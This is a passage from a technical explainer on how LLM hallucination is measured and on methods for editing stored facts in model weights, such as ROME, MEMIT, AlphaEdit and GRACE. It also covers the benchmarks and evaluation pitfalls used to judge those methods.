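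Those early results are already out of date. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, which still included the easier questions, GPT-5.5 had the top accuracy, at 57%. The firm also keeps part of the question set private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that models have not simply memorised the public questions.

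The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is neither *R* nor *C* × *R*. It divides wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In the example, this rate is 100% before any intervention. It falls to 33% after A but stays at 100% after B, even though B corrected a quarter of the wrong answers. A model that always answers and is never partly right scores 100% unless all its answers are correct. By this measure, A reduced hallucination by 67%, compared with 63% per question asked and 46% per attempted answer.

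The real results can mislead in similar ways. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and index imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, although only about 12% of its responses and 13% of its definite answers were wrong. A version of Gemini 4 has the leaderboard's lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion weights, has a rate of 8%. Such a small model probably reaches 8% by declining most questions. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. Their accuracies were 16% and 39%, so both were wrong in a little over half of their attempts, leaving out partly right answers.

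*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer set of 2,104 questions for models without a search tool. The questions cover facts that users care about, have answers in Wikipedia and are hard for open models. Half of them are private. As with WikiProfile, relying on Wikipedia favours facts that models have probably stored.

Many papers on editing and steering still use older benchmarks. Haas and colleagues describe TriviaQA and TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that current models do too well for the scores to distinguish them. The older tests can still register a change in the small open models used in most editing and steering experiments, but a gain on those models is weak evidence that the method would help a leading model.

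TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. In its open-ended form, the model writes an answer and a judge marks truth and informativeness separately. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model can raise its truth score by saying less. If a model becomes more willing to give definite answers, the share that are both true and informative can rise even as the share that are true falls. The multiple-choice form compares the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers. The model writes nothing and cannot decline to answer, so a gain there may not carry over to the answers it would write.

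TriviaQA consists of general trivia questions. PopQA uses templates to turn database entries into questions and records how popular each subject is, which lets researchers check whether an intervention helps with obscure subjects or only with famous ones. Researchers often grade responses on both benchmarks by searching for the reference answer in the text. A response that lists several candidates can then count as correct, whereas the SimpleQA Verified grader treats such a list as not attempted unless the model settles on one.

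Some tests have a narrower purpose. HaluEval measures whether a model can spot an error in text it is given, and Huang notes that better detection does not establish that the model's answers are better. Researchers who edit facts in models have dedicated datasets such as HalluEditBench, and those who study software packages that models invent can measure the share of generated package names that exist.

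### Long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so marking the whole answer right or wrong is too crude. FActScore divides a long answer into small factual claims, checks each against a knowledge source and reports the share supported. A true claim missing from the source lowers the score. LongFact is a set of questions that call for long answers. Its companion scoring method checks claims with web searches, and the score also depends on how many supported claims the answer contains.

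The difference matters whenever an intervention shortens answers. Suppose a model's biography of a scientist contains 40 claims, 28 of them supported, and after the intervention it contains 20 claims, 18 of them supported. The supported share rises from 70% to 90%, and unsupported claims fall from 12 to two, but the reader gets ten fewer supported facts. LongFact's scoring method takes the harmonic mean of the supported share and the number of supported facts divided by a target number, *K*, with the second ratio capped at 1. The score falls from 70% to 60% if *K* is 40, but rises from 82% to 95% if *K* is 18. Like the penalty for a wrong answer in a short-answer test, *K* determines how much completeness counts relative to avoiding errors.

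Missing information may be a larger problem than false claims in long answers. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three families of models wrote from memory. The paper audits a sample claim by claim and concludes that the models' main failure is "silence, not error". An intervention that makes models more cautious could raise the share of their claims that are supported while making them leave out more information.

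### Checking a claimed reduction

Most of the information needed to judge a claim is in the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, which a paper may report only in an appendix or not at all. These are the main things to look for:

- **Questions.** Check whether the test questions are separate from the examples used to build or tune the intervention, and whether the model could have seen them in training. A gain on common misconceptions may not extend to obscure birthdays.
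- **Denominator.** Find out whether the rate is per question asked, per attempted answer or per response that was not correct. If the paper gives the raw counts, the other rates follow from them.
- **Lost right answers.** Look for a comparison question by question, since equal totals can hide many answers that changed from right to wrong. For a method that makes the model decline, a cheap comparison is the original model with the "I don't know" instruction that worked well in Kim and colleagues' experiment.
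- **Length and general ability.** Compare the length of the answers and the number of supported facts. Tests of unrelated skills, and of how well the model predicts ordinary text, can reveal damage that a factual benchmark misses.
- **A random intervention of equal size.** For steering, this means adding a vector of the same length in a random direction, at the same layers and word positions, and repeating the test with several such vectors. If wrong answers fall as much as with the chosen direction, the likely cause is general disruption, such as vaguer answers or more refusals, and the result is no evidence that the chosen direction represents truth.

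## Rewriting a stored fact in the weights

Locate-then-edit methods assume that an identifiable MLP layer stores a fact, such as who OpenAI's chief scientist is, in its weights, and that editing those weights can change the fact without affecting anything else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to look for the layer and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to edit it.

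Most experiments insert a falsehood, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. A model may already assign a fairly high probability to a true correction, so getting it to give that answer is a weak test of the edit. It is unlikely to place the Space Needle in Paris unless the edit has worked. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 such falsehoods, called CounterFact, and most later work on editing uses it.

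### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model on the same sentence several times, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
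3. In a restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one word position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of an activation is the amount of probability that its restoration brings back:

effect = P(right answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(right answer, with noise)

Repeating the third step for every position and layer produces a map of where the model carries the needed information. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, already predicted correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late-layer activations at the end of the sentence helped, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. More surprisingly, restoring middle-layer activations at the last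 token of the subject's name also helped. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

That vector contains the output of every earlier layer, so the researchers next tried to separate the MLP layers from attention. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at once recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLP outputs at the last subject token and 1.6 for the attention outputs. The researchers also repeated the original test with the MLP outputs at that position held at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers helped about as much as before. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a representation of the name into something the later layers can use.

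The average pattern does not hold for every fact. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". Because the trace has to restore ten layers at a time, it also identifies a region rather than a single layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, and they edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the region.

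### The ROME update

ROME changes only the second table of weights in the chosen MLP layer, written *W*₂ in the earlier formula and *W* here. Its input is the key *k*, the pattern of neuron activity that the first table produces for a subject. Its output is the value *v* = *Wk*, which carries the subject's attributes into the residual stream. The edit should make the table return a new value *v*∗ for *k* while changing its output for other keys as little as possible.

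Put all the keys the layer has learned side by side in a matrix *K*, and their values in a matrix *V*. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left *W* as the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². By the standard result for least squares, such a matrix satisfies

*WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ

*C* is, up to a scaling factor, the covariance of the keys without the mean subtracted. It records which directions the keys use heavily. The new matrix *W*′ should have the smallest error among all matrices that obey *W*′*k* = *v*∗ exactly. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, gives

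*W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, so *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ. The condition *W*′*k* = *v*∗ then fixes Λ, and the result is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The factor *v*∗ − *Wk* is the full change the editor wants in the output. For any other key *q*, the output moves by a fraction of that change:

fraction = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

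The fraction is 1 for the edited key. The method is named after the change it makes, a rank-one matrix, which is a single column multiplied by a single row.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens to other facts. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that the table initially returns every key unchanged, and let *k* = (0.6, 0.8) and *v*∗ = (0, 2). The full change is (0, 2) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 1.2), and the denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The new matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.72, 1.96), and it sends *k* to (0, 2), which is *v*∗.

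| Key | Output before | Output after | Fraction of the full change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.224, 1.752) | 0.96 |

A key similar to the edited subject's key also receives nearly the whole edit, which is unintended. If the model represents the Louvre much as it represents the Eiffel Tower, an edit that makes it place the tower in Rome will tend to make it place the Louvre there too. CounterFact tests for this by asking about subjects that share the edited subject's original answer.

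*C* provides some protection. Suppose the learned keys use the first coordinate heavily, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. The fraction for the key (1, 0) falls from 0.60 to 0.21. But (0.8, −0.6), which was unaffected before, now moves by 0.49 of the full change in the opposite direction. The formula minimises the total disturbance over all the keys, though it can still disturb a particular fact badly. The true keys are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 activations that the model produced while processing Wikipedia text.

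### Finding the key and the new value

To obtain *k*, the editor runs the model on several short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the inputs to *W* at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

Finding *v*∗ takes more work, because no one knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris" to the later layers. The editor treats the MLP layer's output at the last subject token as an adjustable vector *z*, and improves it step by step with gradient descent to minimise

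−log P(new answer | sentence, *z*) + λ × (change in predictions after "*subject* is a")

The first term pushes the model towards "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", averaged over several random openings. The second measures how far *z* alters the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is, and λ sets how much this second term counts. The search leaves the weights fixed and stops after at most 20 steps. The final *z* becomes *v*∗, which the formula then writes into *W*. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

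The second term does not always succeed. After GPT-2 XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a Sega racing game, it wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". The output was consistent with the new developer, but it also included a made-up use for the game that fit Microsoft.

The edit also works only from the Space Needle to Paris, because its key represents the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues say that changing the association in both directions takes two edits.

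### Making many edits

ROME handles one fact at a time, and nothing in its formula protects an earlier edit from the next one. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. Let the matrix *K*₁ hold the keys of the new facts, and let *R* hold the change each one needs. The update to a layer is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

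where *C*₀ is the estimated covariance of the old keys multiplied by a chosen weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves more of the old behaviour and writes the new facts less fully. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not insist that any new fact come out exactly. It minimises the combined error on old and new facts. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ equal to the identity, the output for the edited key would move only halfway, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.4). The similar key would move by 0.48 of the full change instead of 0.96.

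MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each should do less damage. In GPT-J, causal tracing suggested layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at layer 8, using the same kind of search as in ROME. It then gives layer 3 an update meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target. Because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, the editor reruns the model and measures the remaining gap before updating layer 4 to close a fifth of it. It continues in this way up to layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest of the gap. In Meng and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, ROME's performance began to degrade at 32 successive edits, while MEMIT still worked with 10,000.

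MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by restricting where a change can go. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀ and look for directions that these keys do not use. Technically, these are the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero. They build a projection matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions, so *PK*₀ = 0. If the editor adds Δ*P* to the weights instead of Δ, then

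(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ + Δ*PK*₀ = *WK*₀

and the outputs for all the preserved keys stay as they were, however large Δ is. With that protection in place, the editor can choose Δ to fit the new facts. Two penalties remain in the calculation, one on large changes and one on disturbing earlier edits.

Protecting a key that resembles the edited one makes the edit harder. If the editor in the two-dimensional example must preserve the output for (0.8, 0.6), the only unused direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the edited key's component along it is only 0.28 in magnitude. Completing the edit would take a weight change about 3.6 times as large as ROME's. With AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes at its standard strength, the output would move only about 7% of the way. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and far more unused directions, but each edit uses up some of them.

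The guarantee is also only approximate, because eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero in practice and Fang and colleagues treat any direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused. It does not cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the true answer was still more likely than the inserted one on 68% of questions about neighbouring subjects, down from 89%, though this was the best result of any method they tried on that model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits but found that the edits had largely failed by 5,000. They point out that AlphaEdit computes its unused directions only once, from a fixed sample, and that the guarantee offers little protection if the editor has picked the wrong token for the subject's key.

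### Corrections that leave the weights alone

Keeping corrections in a separate store avoids disturbing old facts in the same matrix. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that attaches a lookup table to one layer of the model. Each entry contains a saved activation that serves as the key, a replacement output for the layer, and a radius. When a question arrives, GRACE measures the distance from the question's activation to the nearest key. If the distance is within that key's radius, the stored output replaces the layer's own output at the last token of the prompt. Otherwise, the model runs unedited.

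GRACE finds the replacement output by gradient descent, much as ROME does, and adjusts its table as corrections accumulate. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1 and a second error occurs at a distance of 1.5 from an existing key, so the two regions would overlap. If both questions have the same answer, GRACE widens the existing entry's radius to 2 to cover both. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. An error more than 2 away from the existing key gets its own entry with a radius of 1.

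If the radius is too wide, unrelated questions trigger the correction, and if it is too narrow, a rephrased question falls outside it and gets the old answer. The table can also become nearly as long as the list of corrections. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed 1,341 entries to correct 1,392 sentences in biographies for GPT-2 XL, because almost every sentence had a different correct version.

In-context editing needs no access to the model's internals. The editor puts the new fact in the prompt before the question: "The chief scientist of OpenAI is Jakub Pachocki. Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" In the best-known version, IKE, the prompt also includes a few demonstrations, according to *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024). Huang and colleagues tested a version with only the new fact and found that it and GRACE each corrected more of the original wrong answers than any method that changes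 the weights.

The added text takes up space in every prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce this by replacing the editing prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect. With thousands of corrections, the system also needs a way to choose which ones to include. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a retriever that does this. Once a retriever is involved, in-context editing is hard to distinguish from giving the model a document to consult.

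The old fact remains in the weights under both methods. *How to Make LLMs Forget* exploits this by training special tokens that, when added to the prompt, make the model give its original answer instead of the inserted fact. Because the old fact remains, a developer can also undo a bad correction completely by deleting the added entry or sentence.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used ROME partly to test their account of where language models store facts. They tried edits at every layer and token position in GPT-2 XL and got the best results at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where causal tracing had shown the largest effects. They took this match as evidence that the model stores facts there.

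Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that this compares one average with another. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work best on the facts that tracing places there. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many had their largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

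At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor could account for:

| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- |
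| Which layer the editor changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer the editor changed learns almost nothing more from the trace.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the poor results at the last layer. But the finding also held in conditions where scores had more room to differ. Hase and colleagues got similar results with rephrased prompts, questions about neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also tried MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already gave. Across all these combinations of method and task, the choice of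 layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The largest additions came from an artificial task that copies the conditions of causal tracing, in which the editor trains the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. This supports the researchers' interpretation that tracing and editing are different problems. A trace shows where information about the answer is present during the computation, whereas editing requires knowing where a change will alter the output. In a residual stream, that can be almost anywhere before the answer, because a strong enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add later. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to.

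This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, tracing could not have revealed the best layer for a particular fact, and Hase and colleagues' result weakens the ROME account less than it first appears to. The result still undermines the use of successful edits as proof of where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They leave open why an edit should work at so many depths when later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

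More recent results also show that finding where a model recalls facts does not reliably predict whether editing there will work. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models, yet when Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the new answer beat the old one in 99.8% of cases, with little effect on neighbouring subjects. The same method mostly failed in Gemma 2, where Ferrando and colleagues had found something like the usual recall circuit. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a rescaling step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP layer, which would distort the vector calculated for the edit. Each comparison combines separate studies, so neither is a controlled test, but together they suggest that a model's architecture can affect editing more than where the model recalls facts.

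Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing methods to moral judgements, used ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. Given Hase and colleagues' results, this is reasonable if someone has already compared layers on the model. For a new model, trying the edit at several layers on a set of test facts would be more informative than tracing each fact.

A more basic objection is that editing at one token and one layer is shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English, and found that the models also continued "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the edited layer adds the same vector at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later layers would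 have to account for the "not". But the model also recalls ordinary facts from the subject's name, so the problem may lie less in the edit's position than in the search for *v*∗, which rewards the model for saying "English" and includes no example in which it should say something else.

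## Testing whether corrected facts hold and what else changes

Papers that introduce editing methods often report success rates close to 100%. To find out how much of that success came from editing, Huang and colleagues first tested an unedited Llama 2 7B on three standard datasets. It scored 37% on ZsRE, 47% on WikiData-recent and 61% on WikiBio. ROME raised all three scores to 96% or 97%, and two forms of fine-tuning raised them to 100%. The scores after editing don't show how many errors a method can correct, because they include questions the model already answered correctly.

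CounterFact avoids this problem by using false statements as its edits, but editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris is a different task from correcting a mistake. The falsehood conflicts with a great deal that the model has learned, while a correction may conflict with none of it.

### Starting from real errors

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluEditBench, from errors they had verified for each model. They collected 143,557 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 26 topics in areas such as geography, health and business, and dropped any with more than one right answer. They turned the rest into questions for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model gave between 12,600 and 14,400 wrong answers, and they kept about 2,000 of them per model.

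Llama 3 8B wrongly named "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, instead of El Cerro del Aripo. The benchmark tests a correction of this error in five ways.

| Measure | Question after the edit | Successful result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalisation | The same fact reworded, reversed, or as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question | The right answer |
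| Portability | Which mountain range contains the country's highest point? (and longer chains, up to six steps) | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the country's capital? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Robustness | The user objects that the answer is wrong and asks whether it is El Cerro del Aripo, up to ten times | "Yes" each time |

The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, in-context editing and three kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L, FT-M and LoRA). FT-L and FT-M both train a single MLP layer on the new fact, but FT-L limits how far the weights can move, and FT-M trains only on the words of the answer. LoRA trains small additional matrices alongside the original weights.

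FT-M scored 100% on the older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. GRACE corrected the most errors, followed by in-context editing, LoRA and ROME. FT-L corrected the fewest.

### How a test can give away the answer

The way researchers grade answers can inflate success rates, even when the model originally got every test question wrong. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models by having them answer questions as they would for a user. Six editing methods corrected 38.5% of errors on average, compared with 96.8% reported in earlier work.

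Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The tester supplies the correct answer so far and checks only the next token, so the model never builds on its own words. Suppose a model has been edited to say that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, but it still begins its answer with "Walter". A user would get a false answer. With teacher forcing, the tester marks "Walter" wrong, then supplies "Horacio" and checks the next token. The model may now produce "Coppola" and score 50%, counting each name as one token.

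The effect grows with the length of the answer. If a model has probability *p* of getting each token right after a correct beginning, its average teacher-forced score is *p*. Its chance of writing a complete answer of *n* tokens correctly is

*pⁿ*

For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 5, the score is 90%, but the model writes the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time.

The same problem may affect the scores that Huang and colleagues reported before editing. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that an unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on ZsRE when its answers were checked token by token, but 6.6% when it had to write the answer. If Llama 2 7B's 37% came from token-by-token scoring, it overstates how many questions the model could answer. The score would still be a poor baseline for counting corrected errors.

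Yang and colleagues separated the causes by changing the test one step at a time. They used Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions from their benchmark QAEdit, which draws on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact question used in the edit, with teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 99.8 |
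| Task instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| Model writes its own answer, cut off at the correct length | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges whether the answer is right | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| Model decides where to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues consider teacher forcing the most serious flaw because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. For ROME, revealing the length matters more. The edited model's score drops 8 points when it has to continue from its own words, and another 23 when it also has to decide where to stop.

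One edited model gave the right answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then repeated it over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. A user could ignore the repetition, but the second addition is a new false statement. Counting both as failures probably understates how often the edit stored the right answer, but it is a fairer estimate of how often a user would get the right answer without repetition or added errors.

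The table also helps explain why GRACE came first on HalluEditBench but corrected only 1.2% of Llama 2's errors on QAEdit. Putting instructions before the question changes the activation that GRACE compares with its saved keys, so GRACE often fails to apply the correction. HalluEditBench's efficacy questions repeat the original wording, which makes them the easiest case for a method that looks up saved corrections.

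The scoring rule can change which method looks best. CounterFact's usual rule checks only whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT scored highest of four methods on GPT-J under that rule, at 86.6% against 79.4% for in-context editing. When the model had to write the answer, in-context editing scored higher than MEMIT, at 51.1% against 46.2%.

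Searching the model's text for the right answer can also give wrong results, because the answer may appear there for an unrelated reason. Pohl and colleagues gave one edited model the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", for which the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament but later wrote that De Gasperi was born in Rome, so the search counted the response as correct.

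### Rewording, negation and judging a statement

Users rarely repeat the exact question used to make an edit. On HalluEditBench, only in-context editing clearly improved answers to other questions about the same fact. ROME, MEMIT and FT-M made little difference. FT-L and LoRA lowered accuracy on some types of question, and GRACE lowered it on all of them.

Accuracy could fall because the unedited models already answered some of these questions correctly. They could sometimes guess a multiple-choice or yes-or-no answer. As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, they also answered some reworded questions correctly, so an edit can make a model fail a reworded question it would otherwise have got right. GRACE's lower scores mean that some questions fell within a key's radius and triggered a stored output that did not suit them. A likely example is a yes-or-no question that triggers an output meant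 to produce the name of a mountain.

Liu and colleagues found that edited models completed both "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "English", and they measured how common this failure is. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On CounterFact, the edited Llama 3 8B gave the inserted answer to 96% to 98% of ordinary prompts, depending on the method, and to 67% to 77% of prompts ending in "is not". They also edited in negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The edited model still gave the negated answer, such as "English", to 76% to 86% of ordinary prompts.

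Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods fail on all four of their datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 8B gave the inserted answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, although the edits also worked less often on ordinary prompts (65% to 78%). Liu and colleagues also did not test the unedited models on negated prompts. Models of this size may handle such prompts badly even without editing, so editing may be only part of the cause.

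In their other test, Liu and colleagues prompted the edited model to label the inserted statement true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 8B labelled 64.6% of the statements true, although it gave the inserted answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 37.3% true and gave the inserted answer to 93.4% of ordinary prompts. After AlphaEdit edits, the share labelled true was 76.5% for Llama 3 8B and 31.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. They excluded statements that a model had labelled true both before and after the edit, so the scores mostly show how often an edit changed the label from "false" to "true".

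All of these statements were falsehoods, however, and a correction might meet less resistance.

Medical questions are a closer match to practical use. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, took questions from two medical exam datasets that a model answered wrongly. They also wrote new clinical scenarios that depend on the same facts. They made one edit at a time and then tested Llama 3.1 8B, with these results for the two datasets:

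| Method | Original question corrected | New scenario answered correctly | Off-topic right answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 37% and 33% | 44% and 30% | 63% and 62% |
| AlphaEdit | 48% and 44% | 33% and 31% | 76% and 87% |
| GRACE | 35% and 36% | 22% and 29% | 76% and 81% |

Some of these gains could be due to chance. Both exams are multiple-choice, and before editing the models had answered every original question and new scenario incorrectly. On a question with four options, a model that dropped its old answer and picked at random among the other three would be right a third of the time. Testing each question after an unrelated edit of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the medical fact.

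Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to editing a bare answer, such as "Cervical vertebrae", into the model. They instead have the model read a reference text and explain in writing why the answer is right, then edit that explanation into the model. This improved performance by up to 11.3%. The explanation may help because it links the answer to symptoms and mechanisms that a new scenario could mention.

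### Consequences of a corrected fact

A model that learns the true highest point of Trinidad and Tobago should also be able to name the mountain range it is in. On HalluEditBench, in-context editing slightly improved accuracy on questions that take two to six steps to answer. The other methods mostly made the models less accurate on these questions.

An unedited model can get the first step wrong and still answer the later ones correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that it has memorised some of the answers. Some questions also do not depend on the corrected fact. Llama 3 8B, for example, named Vincenzo as the founder of Fiat instead of Giovanni Agnelli. A follow-up question asks for the founder's nationality, and "Italian" is a natural answer in either case. When an edited model gets such a question wrong, the edit has probably damaged other information about Fiat stored in the model. The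 portability scores therefore combine failures to use the new fact with losses of old ones.

Results on RippleEdits, a dataset that tests both the consequences of an edit and whether older knowledge survives it, fit this interpretation. Pohl and colleagues found that when models had to write their answers, an unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than GPT-J edited with any of the four methods (47.5% to 53.7%).

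The missing consequences may be due to how models recall facts. ROME and MEMIT add the name of the mountain at the last token of "Trinidad and Tobago". To name the mountain range, the model must then recall a fact about El Cerro del Aripo, but that name is not in the text, so the layers that usually recall facts about a name have no token to work on. In-context editing puts the name in the prompt, which would explain its small advantage. Having the model write out each step might help the other methods for the same reason.

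In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automatically generate questions about the consequences of each edit. They collect related facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and use the program AMIE3 to find regularities among those facts. A language model then turns the regularities into questions. They report a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on their consequences.

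This is weak evidence about current models because the experiments use only GPT-2 models, and ROME barely worked on them. On one dataset, the edited GPT-2 Medium gave exactly the right answer for 7.6% of edited facts and 3.6% of related ones. On the other dataset, it got none of either right. The rules are also not strictly logical. One example changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and expects her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses usually share a citizenship. A model that still considered him British would lose points for a reasonable answer.

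### Side effects on the same subject

HalluEditBench tests locality with questions about another property of the edited subject, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is after a correction to its chief scientist. FT-M kept about 80% of these answers unchanged on Mistral 7B, and in-context editing kept about 60% unchanged on Llama 3 8B. Every other method kept fewer than 40% unchanged on both models.

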